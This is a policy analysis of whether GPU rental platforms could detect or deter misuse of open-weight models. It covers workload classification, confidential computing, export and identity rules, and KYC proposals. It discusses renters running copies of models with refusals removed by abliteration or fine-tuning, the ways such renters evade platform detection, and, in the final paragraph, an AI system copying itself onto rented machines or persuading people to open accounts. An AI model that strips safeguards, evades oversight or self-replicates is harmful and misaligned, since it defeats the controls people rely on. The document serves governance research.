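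*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models training as a regular rhythm in a data center's power draw and inference as noise with no characteristic frequency. Even if real data centers behave this way, a power reading for the whole site does not identify which customer is responsible.

A GPU platform could therefore probably tell that a customer was fine-tuning a model, but it would not learn what the training examples contained, and most fine-tuning is harmless. False alarms would also be a problem. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier detected 98.9% of training but wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work. If those rates applied to entire rentals, and 100 of 10,000 rentals involved fine-tuning, the classifier would correctly flag 99 of them and wrongly flag 303 of the other 9,900. About three out of four flagged customers would not have been fine-tuning. Heim and colleagues raise a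 similar concern about a 5% error rate if platforms had to report customers to a regulator.

Identifying a model's family is harder but may be possible. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that reached 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, using records from a computing cluster at MIT. They caution that researchers had run most of the jobs themselves, with more uniform software and hardware than a commercial platform would have. Rahman and Tajdari's WAVE system identified inference workloads with 87% to 93% accuracy from detailed measurements of individual GPU calculations. Taking those measurements added 1,200% to 5,300% to the running time. Renters would notice the delay, since an answer that normally takes ten seconds would take two to nine minutes.

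None of these studies tried to distinguish a model from a copy without refusals, and it probably would not work. The two have the same layers and number of parameters, and they perform the same calculations for each token with slightly different numbers. The altered copy may write longer answers to dangerous questions, but long answers are common for other reasons too. Fine-tuning a model on the rented machine to remove its refusals would show up as training, but abliteration requires no such training, and a renter who downloads an already altered model only runs inference. Heim and colleagues conclude that providers currently cannot verify which specific model a customer deploys without looking at the customer's code or data.

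### Confidential computing

Confidential computing uses features of the processor and GPU to prevent the host from reading data in memory, even while a program is working on it. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, uses it in Model Vault Encrypted, a service that runs a model on hardware reserved for one customer.

In Cohere's *Security Model*, the cloud provider starts a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, on an Intel or AMD processor that encrypts the virtual machine's memory. The virtual machine uses an NVIDIA GPU running in a confidential mode, and the link between the two is also encrypted. The provider can start and stop this protected environment but cannot read what is inside.

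The customer needs proof that the environment is genuine, since a dishonest provider could set up an ordinary machine and claim that it was protected. The hardware computes hashes of the firmware, the operating system and the inference program, and signs these hashes with keys that trace back to Intel and NVIDIA. An Intel service then compares them with the expected values. The customer's software connects only if this check, called remote attestation, succeeds. It then encrypts the prompt so that only the protected environment can decrypt it. The model runs in that environment, which encrypts the answer before sending it back.

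Cohere's *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted* describes the loss of speed as modest. Calculations inside the GPU run as fast as before, and the main slowdown comes from encrypting data as it moves between the processor and the GPU. The service is still in beta.

Cohere and the cloud provider can still see the name of the model, because the system needs it to route requests. They can also see when requests arrive, how many bytes pass in each direction, how quickly the model responds and how busy the hardware is. This includes much of the information that workload classification relies on, so a host could recognize that a language model is running without being able to read the conversation.

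Cohere lists attacks that require deep physical access to the hardware among the risks that remain with confidential computing. Guards and cameras make these attacks difficult in a data center. An individual host on a marketplace may keep the machine at home and can take as much time as they like. Confidential computing therefore gives renters weaker protection on marketplaces, where they also know least about the machine's owner.

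Cohere supplies the model, so its service is not self-hosting. Renters who want the same protection for their own model need a host that offers confidential virtual machines, and they have to check the attestation themselves. A standard container cannot provide this protection, because the host's operating system controls the container.

Attestation could also help the platform. Heim and colleagues suggest that, with further development, customers could use confidential computing to prove specific facts about a workload without revealing the rest. For example, a renter might prove that the loaded weights match the published version of R1 while keeping every prompt private. The platform would then know whether the copy had been altered, which outside measurements cannot show, but only for renters who agreed to take part.

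### The morning after

Suppose someone rents a machine with eight H200s from an individual host at seven in the evening. They start vLLM from a template, download about 700 GB of weights from Hugging Face and chat with the model over SSH. Nobody else uses the model, and they delete the machine at eleven.

| Party | What its records could show the next morning | What it could have learned only by looking that evening |
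|---|---|---|
| Platform | The account and payment, eight H200s for four hours, the template and start command, any logs and GPU readings it kept | The prompts, if its staff had administrator rights on the machine |
| Host | When the machine was busy, how much data it transferred, power and GPU readings if it saved them | The exact weights, every prompt and every answer |
| Host's internet provider | A very large download from Hugging Face's servers, then a small encrypted connection to one address | Nothing more |
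| Hugging Face | The exact files requested, the machine's IP address, the renter's Hugging Face account if they logged in | Nothing more |
| Card company | A payment to the platform | Nothing more |
| Other renters | At most, that the machine was unavailable | Nothing, unless a side channel worked |

Each company may have deleted some of these records or never kept them. Runpod keeps its audit log of account activity for a period that depends on the customer's plan. The host loses the most access overnight. It could have read the whole conversation at ten in the evening, but the memory is gone by morning, so the host knows what was said only if it looked or made a copy before then. If the renter had stopped the machine instead of deleting it, the weights and any saved chats would still be on the disk.

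Some entries in the table would be different if the renter had made slightly different choices. If they had opened a chat page through the platform's web proxy, the prompts would have passed through systems run by the platform or its network supplier. On a serverless service, the platform would have handled every prompt and answer. If vLLM had printed the requests, the platform's logs might still contain them.

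Whether anyone could tell that the model was an altered copy depends on whether it was altered before or after the renter downloaded it. If it was already altered, Hugging Face would have the repository's name, and the platform might also have it in the start command. If the renter edited the weights on the rented machine, probably only the host could have found out.

An investigator who already suspected this renter could combine the platform's records with Hugging Face's. The platform could connect the account to a machine and an IP address, and Hugging Face could connect that address to a particular set of weights. Together, the records could show that the renter downloaded a particular model and kept eight GPUs running for four hours. To find out what the renter asked the model, the investigator would need a log, a copy the host made that evening, or the renter's computer.

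## What the law requires platforms to know

Identification laws require a company to find out who every customer is and keep a record of it. Sanctions laws forbid the company to serve certain people. Export controls restrict who can obtain certain technology, such as advanced chips, and the United States has begun to extend that idea to rented computing power. A GPU platform can comply with one of these laws and break another, for example if it checks a customer's passport but rents them a machine even though they are on a sanctions list.

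US sanctions law already applies to every American platform. It bans business with people on the Treasury Department's sanctions list and with almost anyone in a few embargoed territories. Companies can mostly decide how to avoid such customers, but the Treasury can fine a company even if it did not know it was serving one. BitPay, which processes cryptocurrency payments for Vast.ai, paid $507,375 in 2021 to settle a case of this kind. It had screened the merchants that used its service but not their buyers, although it had IP addresses and other data that placed some of those buyers in Iran, Cuba and Crimea. A GPU platform that logs IP addresses but relies on customers to say where they live could face a similar case.

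Export controls depend on other facts about the customer. An American supplier would need a license to sell a B200 to a software company in Shanghai, even if the company gave its real name and appeared on no sanctions list. Until November 2026, the same company could rent B200s in another country without anyone needing a license.

### The 2024 proposal for identity checks

President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on January 19, 2021, in response to foreign hackers who rented American servers, launched attacks from them and moved on before investigators could trace them. The order directed the Commerce Department to write regulations requiring American providers of infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the rental of raw computing, storage and networking, to verify the identity of foreign customers. Because the order applies only to the department, it requires nothing of platforms until Commerce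 issues a final rule.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 also directed Commerce to require a report whenever a foreign customer rented computing power to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. Until Commerce set its own criteria, the order applied this requirement to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Eight H200s running at their full 16-bit speed for four hours perform about 1.1 × 10^20 operations, roughly a millionth of that threshold.

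On January 29, 2024, Commerce published a proposed rule covering both orders. It defined IaaS as a service on which customers can run software they choose. That describes a rented machine on Runpod or Vast.ai, and probably also a serverless GPU service that runs the customer's container. A hosted inference API seems to fall outside the definition if its customers can only send prompts to the company's own model.

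Each provider would have needed a written customer identification program. It would have collected each customer's name, address, email address, phone number, IP addresses, and means and source of payment, including the wallet address for a cryptocurrency payment. Only foreign customers would have had to pass an identity check before opening an account, but the provider would have had to take reasonable steps to confirm that customers who said they were American were telling the truth. It could have used documents or other methods for these checks, and would have kept the records for two years after the account closed. Foreign resellers of American services would have needed equivalent programs. Commerce could have exempted providers that ran a good program for deterring abuse.

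The proposal would have given providers 15 days to report a foreign customer's training run. It would also have let Commerce restrict or ban accounts held by particular foreigners, or by customers throughout a country, if they had a record of using American servers for cyberattacks.

The proposal suited large cloud companies better than marketplaces. Vast.ai's American hosts offer computing for rent, so on a literal reading they, as well as the platform, might have needed identification programs, even though hosts don't learn renters' names. On Akash, the duty would presumably have fallen on each American provider.

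Commerce had not finalized the rule when Trump returned to office in January 2025. On his first day he revoked Executive Order 14110, which had directed Commerce to require the training reports. He left his own Executive Order 13984 in place, so Commerce could still finalize the identity checks, but it would probably have to drop the reports or find another legal basis for them.

The proposal most likely still has no legal force, nearly three years after publication. There is no clear sign that Commerce has finalized or formally withdrawn it. The export rule of November 2026 does not finalize it, because that rule amends only the export regulations and the proposal belonged to a different part of the federal rulebook. The Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reproduces a January 2026 House debate in which Representative Gabe Amo complained that there were no clear or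 consistent safeguards against adversaries using American chips remotely. Runpod and Vast.ai also describe no identity check for foreign customers who pay by card.

### How renting chips became an export matter

For many years, US export law covered shipping a chip abroad but not letting someone use it over the internet. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, advised in January 2009 that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud. It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. The reasoning was that nobody exports a chip that stays where it is. A Chinese company that could not buy H100s could therefore rent them in a country such as Malaysia.

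The bureau narrowed this position somewhat in May 2025. It warned suppliers that they might need a license if they knew that a data center would use their chips to train models for Chinese companies and that those models would support weapons programs or military intelligence. Ordinary commercial rental remained outside the controls.

A much broader restriction, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19, 2026. It is an interim final rule, which means it applies immediately, though the public can comment on it until January 19, 2027. It uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI throughout, following a recent executive order. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries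 to get around the limits on physical shipments.

The rule restricts the supply of chips to data centers that rent them to certain customers, but it does not declare that renting out a chip is an export. Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data center needs a license if they know it will provide a significant volume of computing power, directly or indirectly, to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The requirement covers exports, shipments from one foreign country to another and transfers within a foreign country. The bureau decides on applications case by case.

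*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that more than 20 countries are embargoed, including China, Iran and North Korea. Johnson says the restriction applies to data centers in those countries, but under the text of the rule it depends on where the customer is headquartered, wherever the data center is. The rule therefore covers the Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company.

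If a data center that already has its chips starts providing a significant volume of computing power to such companies, its owner or operator also needs a license for the change of use. Data centers that were already doing so before the rule came out have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license if they want to continue. The bureau exempts commercial recommender systems, such as the programs that choose what a shopping site or social network displays.

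In US export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, and a company cannot protect itself by deliberately avoiding the facts. The rule also requires data centers and chip exporters to investigate their customers, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls them. A passport scan from the employee who opened the account would not show who owns or controls the customer.

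Machines inside the United States seem largely unaffected. The bureau writes that the control applies to data centers "wherever located", but it still requires an export, reexport or in-country transfer, and the regulations use "in-country" to mean within a foreign country. A GPU that has always been in Texas has gone through none of these, so a Chinese company could apparently still rent a large cluster there without a license under this rule.

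In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster says the bureau makes contestable assertions in the rule about the legal status of earlier data center projects that served Chinese companies remotely. Operators who relied on the advice from 2009 and 2014 therefore have reason to worry about their past projects as well as their future contracts.

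Two other changes could affect which machines are available to rent. Shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now requires a license, because the bureau sees a high risk that the chips would be diverted from there. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the supplier reports the transactions. Independent hosts in those five countries may find it harder to buy new hardware. The bureau also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era regulation it had never enforced. The rule would have created export controls on the weights of some closed models, but not on published weights.

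An earlier rule includes a know-your-customer (KYC) requirement, but it applies to chips sold to China and Macau, and American platforms with machines in the United States have no such duty. The rule, published in the Federal Register in January 2026, sets conditions for licensing the sale of certain chips. One condition is that the company receiving them uses "rigorous" KYC procedures to prevent unauthorized parties from using them remotely.

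### How much computing power is 12 million TPP?

The November rule sets the limit for a significant volume of computing power at 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), the export regulations' measure of a chip's power:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

Nvidia lists the H100's peak speed as 3,958 trillion operations per second at 8 bits. That speed relies on a shortcut for calculations in which half the numbers are zero. TPP is based on the ordinary speed, which is half as high, so the H100's TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. At 16 bits the chip is half as fast, so its TPP is about the same.

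Each H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so a customer would need 758 of them to exceed the limit of 12,000,000. The H200 has the same TPP because it calculates at the same speed. At Runpod's late-November price of $5.29 per GPU-hour, 758 H200s would cost about $4,000 an hour, if Runpod had that many available.

It takes fewer chips to reach the limit if they are newer. The B200 performs about 4,500 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, for a TPP of 36,000. The B300 is no faster at 8 bits, but Nvidia increased its 4-bit speed to about 13,500 trillion operations per second. The regulations use whichever precision gives the highest result, so the B300's TPP is about 54,000.

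| GPU | TPP of one GPU | GPUs needed to exceed the limit | Eight GPUs as a share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 | 1.1% |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 | 2.4% |
| B300 | about 54,000 | about 223 | 3.6% |

A machine that can run DeepSeek-R1 uses about 1% of the allowance, and one that can run Kimi K3 uses less than 4%. Even the 64-GPU clusters that Runpod offers on request would use only 8% with H200s or 19% with B200s.

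TPP measures how fast a chip can calculate, not how long someone uses it, so eight H200s count as 126,656 TPP whether they are rented for four hours or a year. DeepSeek reported that training V3, R1's predecessor, took 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with the same calculating speed but slower connections. At that rate, a company that stayed just under the limit with 757 GPUs could repeat the job in about five months. The limit therefore slows the training of a model that size on rented foreign machines but doesn't prevent it.

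### Adding up customers and data centers

It is unclear whether the limit on a data center's computing power for companies from embargoed countries applies to each company separately or to all of them together. The rule's introduction refers to access for "an entity", which suggests a separate limit for each customer, but its summary refers to "companies" in the plural. Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider serving these customers on separate machines from everyone else, which would be more useful if the limit applies to them collectively.

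Whether the limit applies to each customer or to their combined total matters a great deal to a platform with many small customers. Suppose 95 Chinese start-ups each rent one machine with eight H100s in the same foreign data center. Each uses about 1% of the limit, but together they reach 12,032,320 TPP and exceed it. If the limit applies to each customer, the platform only has to investigate the few who rent hundreds of GPUs. If it applies to the total, the export control would work much like an identification law, because the platform would need to know the headquarters and parent company of almost every business customer at a large foreign site. Its alternative would be to keep the site too small to exceed the limit even if all its customers were Chinese.

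The limit also applies across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Independent hosts on Vast.ai are not normally networked this way, so the platform could argue that a host in Poland and another in Norway are separate even though renters find both on the same website. A serverless service that sends each request to whichever location has a free GPU looks more like a linked system. The limit may therefore apply differently to Runpod's ordinary and serverless rentals.

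It is also unclear who on a marketplace would have the relevant knowledge, because the host that owns the chips doesn't know the renters, and the platform that has the renters' details may own no chips. Runpod's existing sanctions declaration would not help much, because customers don't have to state in it whether they have a Chinese parent company. The rule also covers indirect access, such as a Chinese company buying a large volume of answers from an American API company that rents GPUs in Europe. In that case, the GPU platform would know only the API company.

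### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has been considering a simpler approach that would let the bureau regulate remote access directly. The Remote Access Security Act would add access "through a network connection, including the internet or a cloud computing service" to the activities that the main export control law covers. The bureau could then require a license to rent out a controlled chip even if the chip never moved, which would remove the apparent exception for machines in the United States.

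The bill alone would not require platforms to check identities. It covers foreigners' access to controlled items in another location, and only if the Secretary of Commerce determines that the use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. In the House debate, Representative Michael Baumgartner said the definition covers people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China. The text in the Congressional Record has only the phrase "a foreign person", so the bureau could apply it to other countries. The definition also includes negligent access, so a platform might face a civil penalty for failing to notice who was using its machines. Criminal penalties would still require the same proof of intent as before.

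The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *House passes Remote Access Security Act to limit adversaries remote access*, 2026). Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden had introduced a Senate version the month before (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). The House bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

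In June, Lawler (2026), the sponsor of the Remote Access Security Act, tried another route by proposing in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* to add the bill's whole text to a larger one. Later that month, the advocacy group FDD Action endorsed the bill in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), which still said that it would close a loophole. There is no sign that the bill has since become law. The design of the November rule also suggests that it has not, because a bureau with direct power over remote access would have had less reason to regulate it through the supply of chips. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

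### Identification laws in China, India and the European Union

China already requires the identity checks that Commerce proposed in 2024, and applies them to its own citizens as well as foreigners. Under its law against telecom and online fraud, in force since December 2022, providers of cloud services and server hosting must obtain a customer's real identity at sign-up and refuse anyone who will not supply it. Individuals usually verify their identity with a national identity number and a face scan, or through an already verified payment account. GPUhub's real-name check for renters who open a machine to the internet resembles the checks these rules require.

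CERT-In, the Indian government's computer emergency response team, issued India's rules in April 2022. Data centers, cloud companies and virtual server providers must record customers' "validated" names, addresses and phone numbers, the IP addresses they use, the dates of the rental and the ownership of corporate customers. They must also record why the customer is hiring the service, and keep all these records for at least five years after the customer leaves. A renter could truthfully give "testing a language model" as the purpose without naming the model or mentioning that it no longer refuses requests.

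The Indian rules also show how companies can avoid an identification law. They apply to VPN services, which hide a user's IP address, and several large VPN companies responded by removing their servers from India. Their customers could still get Indian IP addresses through servers in other countries. GPU renters can move even more easily, because a machine in another country runs the same model just as well.

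The European Union has no general requirement to verify people who rent GPUs. Its main cybersecurity directive, NIS2, requires cloud and data center companies to protect their systems and report serious incidents, but its rules on verifying customers apply to internet domain names. The AI Act places duties on companies that develop and deploy AI systems and does not require GPU platforms to identify renters. EU sanctions on Russia restrict the sale of high-performance computing services to Russian organizations, so European platforms need to know at least whether a business customer is Russian.

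However, EU law may require platforms to identify hosts. Under the Digital Services Act, an online marketplace must collect a business seller's name, address, payment account and identity document or electronic equivalent before the seller can offer services to consumers in the EU, and must make reasonable efforts to check that the information is reliable. Vast.ai could well count as such a marketplace because renters choose among offers from independent hosts. The case is weaker for Runpod, which assigns the machine itself. Marketplaces run by small companies are exempt. The act also prevents EU governments from requiring platforms to monitor everything their customers store, so a general duty to look for altered models would be hard to reconcile with it.

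### One machine for one evening

The legal position of someone who rents eight H200s for an evening depends mainly on where they live and which platform they use. The table assumes the renter is a private individual who is not on a sanctions list and uses the machine for themselves.

| Renter | Platform | Must the platform verify their name? | May it rent them the machine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident of Ohio | Vast.ai | No | Yes |
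| Resident of Lyon | Vast.ai | No, though the 2024 proposal would have required it | Yes |
| Resident of Shanghai | Vast.ai | Not under US law | Probably yes, under US law |
| Resident of Shanghai | A Chinese cloud company | Yes | Yes, after the check |
| Resident of Bengaluru | An Indian cloud company | Yes, and it must record the purpose | Yes |
| Resident of Tehran | Vast.ai | No | No, with narrow exceptions |

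Only sanctions law, among these rules, has any practical effect on the renters in Ohio and Lyon. The platform might check their names against the Treasury's list or check which country their IP addresses are in, and they would probably never notice.

The answer for the renter in Shanghai who uses Vast.ai is less certain. The November rule covers entities with a headquarters, which a private person does not have, and one machine is far below the limit. But if the same person rents the machine for an employer based in Shanghai, its 126,656 TPP could count toward a foreign data center's total. Vast.ai could not easily tell these cases apart, because the account, payment card and machine could be the same in both.

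## Whether GPU rental should be a point of control

None of the laws described so far targets the misuse of a published model on one rented machine. Researchers have proposed using companies that rent out computing power as a checkpoint for AI, but most wanted to oversee the training of new, very powerful models. Their arguments apply only partly to someone who downloads a finished model and runs it for an evening.

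### The proposals of 2023 and 2024

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government require KYC checks on customers who use a very large amount of computing power. The suggested starting threshold was about the number of operations used to train GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million. A customer approaching the threshold would have to identify its company, directors and owners and say broadly what the computing was for. The provider would check these names against government lists, keep records and report high-risk customers. It would cut off anyone who reached the threshold without completing the checks.

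Egan and Heim left inference out of their proposal. They knew that some dangerous models need little computing power, but they argued that a threshold low enough to cover every AI model would burden the industry and produce too much information to be useful. They suggested combining their scheme with the identity checks that President Trump had ordered in 2021, so that every customer would get a light check and only those above the threshold would get the full one.

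Heim and colleagues developed the idea in 2024 and gave providers four roles. As securers, providers protect models and data from theft. As record keepers, they store basic information about customers and their usage so that investigators can later connect an incident to a person. As verifiers, they check customers' identities and some of their claims about their work. As enforcers, they restrict or cut off customers who break the rules. To spare individuals and small businesses, the scheme covers only customers with enough computing power to develop or deploy the most capable models, mainly large companies.

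### From a training run to one machine

A threshold on the scale of GPT-4's training would never affect someone who rents a single machine. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, mention 10^25 operations as a possible first limit on training. Eight H200s running nonstop at full speed would take about 40 years to reach that limit. If a person chats with DeepSeek-R1 for four hours and the model writes 576,000 tokens, that takes about 4 × 10^16 operations, or 0.04% of what the machine could do in that time.

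Egan and Heim expected customers to fall into two groups, a few above or near the threshold and everyone else far below it, which makes it fairly easy to decide whom to check. Customers who rent eight H200s don't divide this way, because a fraud group, a biology lab and a software company may rent the same machine for the same number of hours.

The four roles also change when anyone can download the weights. Protecting the weights from theft becomes pointless. Record keeping still works well, because the platform only has to store which customer had which machine and when. Verification can establish the customer's identity but not which model is running. On enforcement, Heim and colleagues consider it highly feasible to cut off a customer, but currently impossible to block a particular model without looking at the customer's code or data.

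Later work pays more attention to inference, but mostly at large scale. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) suggests that cloud companies report customers whose inference uses more computing power than the model's training did, and expects this to work less well than oversight of training. One machine with eight H200s would have to run at full speed for about 13 years to use as much computing power as the training of V3, R1's predecessor. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that adding inference to the existing thresholds would cause serious problems. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that providers report twice a year how many operations each customer used. The formula accounts for how busy the chips were, so the figure for a person chatting alone with R1 would be very small.

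*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) deals with inference most directly. Ansari argues that providers could act as intermediaries for inference as well as training, but that nobody has worked out how. KYC for training concerns a few large customers with long jobs, while inference involves huge numbers of small, often automated requests. Ansari examines 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and finds that companies already use the underlying technology for 15 of them. But the evidence for this comes from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon's Bedrock service, which run the models and receive every prompt. A company that only rents out machines does neither, so most of these methods would not work for it.

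Ansari also observes that fine-tuning can remove the controls inside a model, while controls outside it may survive. This is probably the best reason to consider rental platforms as a point of control, because a renter who fine-tunes R1 to stop refusing requests still cannot delete the platform's records.

### The argument in five premises

To justify a checkpoint for single machines, its supporters have to defend five premises:

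1. Running the largest open-weight models takes machines that most people have to rent.
2. Platforms can identify renters at a tolerable cost.
3. A platform can tell enough about a workload to know when to act.
4. The rules would reach enough suppliers that renters could not simply move.
5. The benefits outweigh the loss of privacy and access.

All five premises must hold if a scheme is meant to prevent misuse by new customers, but the premise about workloads is unnecessary if the scheme only helps the police trace misuse afterwards.

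### Do people have to rent?

Nearly everyone who wants to use the very largest open-weight models needs to rent GPUs, unless a hosted API is good enough for them. Someone who wants to use one of these models with its refusals removed and without being monitored will usually need to rent.

However, many kinds of misuse don't require the largest models. A model that fits on a gaming graphics card can write a convincing phishing email. Egan and Heim themselves mention specialized models that need little computing power and have already raised concerns about biological and chemical weapons. Ansari adds that developers keep fitting more capability into models that run on consumer hardware.

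Supporters can reply that model size still matters for the hardest tasks, such as finding unknown flaws in software. Controls on GPU rental might keep some people from using the newest capabilities for these tasks until smaller models catch up. This benefit would be real but temporary, and the controls would do little against ordinary fraud.

### Can platforms identify renters at a tolerable cost?

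Platforms already have payment records for most customers, and Runpod and Vast.ai verify the identity of their hosts. The Commerce Department estimated that each customer identity check under its 2024 proposal would take 20 minutes and cost $39. That is almost a quarter of the price of renting eight H200s for an evening, but a customer would normally go through the full check only once.

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents hosting, cloud and domain name companies, told the department that its estimate of $39 per customer was far too low. It cited a survey in which banks spent $500 to $4,500 on each know-your-customer (KYC) review and took 31 to 210 days. A platform with 10,000 new customers a year would spend $390,000 at the department's rate and $5 million at even the lowest bank rate.

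The banks' costs are a poor guide to the cost of checking a student's passport. Bank reviews can include a company's owners and the source of its money, and the survey probably covered many complicated corporate customers. Specialist companies can automatically compare a passport with a live picture of the customer, usually for a few dollars at most. The banks' costs are a better guide for business customers, because the 2024 proposal would have required platforms to identify anyone who owned at least a quarter of a foreign business customer.

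Fixed costs are a more serious problem for small platforms. One of the coalition's members estimated that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million to set up an identification program. A company of Runpod's size could easily afford that, but a new marketplace with a few hundred customers might have to close. Exempting small companies would solve this problem, but people who want to avoid the check could then rent from the exempt companies.

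The coalition also objected that a rule for foreign customers would cover everyone, because a platform cannot tell who is foreign without checking. Facing fines of up to $250,000 per violation, companies would tend to collect too much information. They would have to protect large collections of identity documents from thieves, and an outside verifier that served many platforms would be an even more attractive target. A presidential advisory committee on telecommunications security warned in 2023 that KYC rules could expand the market for stolen identities, because attackers would buy the credentials they needed to pass the checks.

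Resellers are harder to deal with. The coalition points out that the company that owns the machines may have no information about a reseller's customers, and resellers don't want to share customer lists with a supplier that could take the business. A law could require resellers to run their own checks, as the 2024 proposal did, but the coalition complained that the proposal did not make clear who counted as a reseller. An API company that sells answers from R1 does not let its customers install software, so the coalition wanted the department to confirm that such companies fell outside the definition. If they fall outside it, a person can use a model on a rented GPU without anyone having to verify their identity.

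### Does a platform know enough to act?

A platform can sometimes act without knowing what a customer is running. It can refuse someone on a sanctions list, recognize a customer it has already suspended, or close an account after a credible complaint. It may also notice a start command that names an altered model.

*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) describes how a cloud company could monitor customers more closely without reading everything. An automated system would examine selected customers' activity and keep logs for inspection only when it found strong signs of a particular kind of misuse. The paper proposes this for services where the company runs the model for its customers. On an ordinary rented machine, the platform would first have to get inside the renter's container, which would be much more intrusive.

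The same paper discusses looking for unusual amounts of inference instead. An attacker and the company that wrote a large program might both keep a model busy for days searching it for security flaws. According to the paper, misuse is also unlikely to use enough computing power to stand out to a cloud company.

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition says its members have no means of monitoring customers' workloads and no staff qualified to judge an AI model. The first claim is too strong for the industry as a whole, since providers told Heim and colleagues that they often collect technical measurements. The second is more convincing. Even if a small hosting company learns that a customer is running an altered R1, those measurements don't help it decide whether the customer is a criminal or a safety researcher.

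Platforms could also ask customers to state what they plan to do with the GPUs. Egan and Heim include such a statement in their scheme but admit that it would be hard to verify. A fraudster would lie, and although the lie might later help justify closing the account or support a prosecution, it would not prevent the first offense.

A platform can act on who the customer is and on what third parties report. It rarely has grounds to stop a new customer with a clean record. Better measurements would not change that, because harmful and harmless uses of a model look much the same from outside.

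### Would renters simply move?

A company that wants to train a frontier model has few data centers to choose from. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide have more than 10 megawatts of capacity, enough for a large training run. American technology companies own most of them. Customers also need thousands of chips close together and usually have to negotiate with a sales team. A rule that applies to a few dozen companies could therefore cover most large training runs.

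Governments could use the supply of chips to extend oversight to foreign providers. Heim and colleagues discuss a "club approach", in which countries get the most advanced chips only if they adopt the oversight rules. The United States already makes access to its banking system depend on compliance with international standards against money laundering, which is a similar approach.

This kind of pressure can work quickly. Within days of the November 2026 export rule, companies selling Nvidia chips told GPU rental firms they would not sell them chips if any of the capacity went to Chinese companies (Stan (2026), *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*). Nvidia also began to require lists of the rental firms' customers before allocating chips, according to a report in The Information summarized in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing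 Over GPUs* (Faisal (2026)). A rental firm in a country without a KYC law may comply with these demands because it needs the chips.

But Nvidia's pressure works best on firms that are waiting for new chips. Hosts that already own H100s or A100s don't need Nvidia's permission to rent them out, and eight of either can run R1 at 4 bits. Nvidia also asks how much capacity each customer needs in order to decide where its chips go, so the lists cover large customers and won't include someone who rents a machine for one evening next spring.

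A person running a finished model needs only one willing supplier. A machine with eight H200s draws roughly 10 kilowatts, a thousandth of the capacity of the smallest data centers in Egan and Heim's estimate, which is why many more companies can offer one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Ansari's companion paper, notes that a customer refused by one provider can spread the work over several providers or countries. Someone who needs a single machine can rent it from another website without splitting the work, or from a provider on Akash, where no central company approves the rental.

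Platforms could warn each other about customers they have banned. Egan and Heim suggest a technique called private set intersection, which lets two companies find the names on both their lists without revealing the others. They caution that US competition law may limit what rivals can share, although regulators have accepted some sharing about cyberthreats. This would help against repeat offenders who use their real names, but not against people who use someone else's identity or rent from a company that doesn't take part.

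Supporters can fairly reply that a control on GPU rental doesn't have to stop everyone. Moving to another provider takes time and perhaps money, and trusting an unknown host abroad adds risk. This might make an impulsive or inexperienced person give up, but it would not stop a professional fraud group, which already buys stolen cards and hijacked accounts.

The coalition expects some honest customers to choose foreign companies too, because they value their privacy, and Egan and Heim acknowledge the same risk if the United States acts alone. At worst, American platforms would lose customers while the people the rule was meant to catch rented elsewhere, beyond the reach of American investigators.

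### Is the gain worth the loss of privacy and access?

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot take them back. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after that, but only at the right chokepoints. A rental platform is one of the few companies that can switch off a machine running the model.

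An identity check at the rental stage is also much milder than restricting the models. Anthropic and Nvidia oppose blanket bans on open-weight models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). Under an identity check, developers could still publish weights, and anyone willing to show identification could run them.

Egan and Heim mention another benefit of platforms checking that every customer is a real person or company. It would make it harder for an AI system to spread like a computer worm by renting machines on which to copy itself, although the system could still hijack an existing account or persuade a person to open one.

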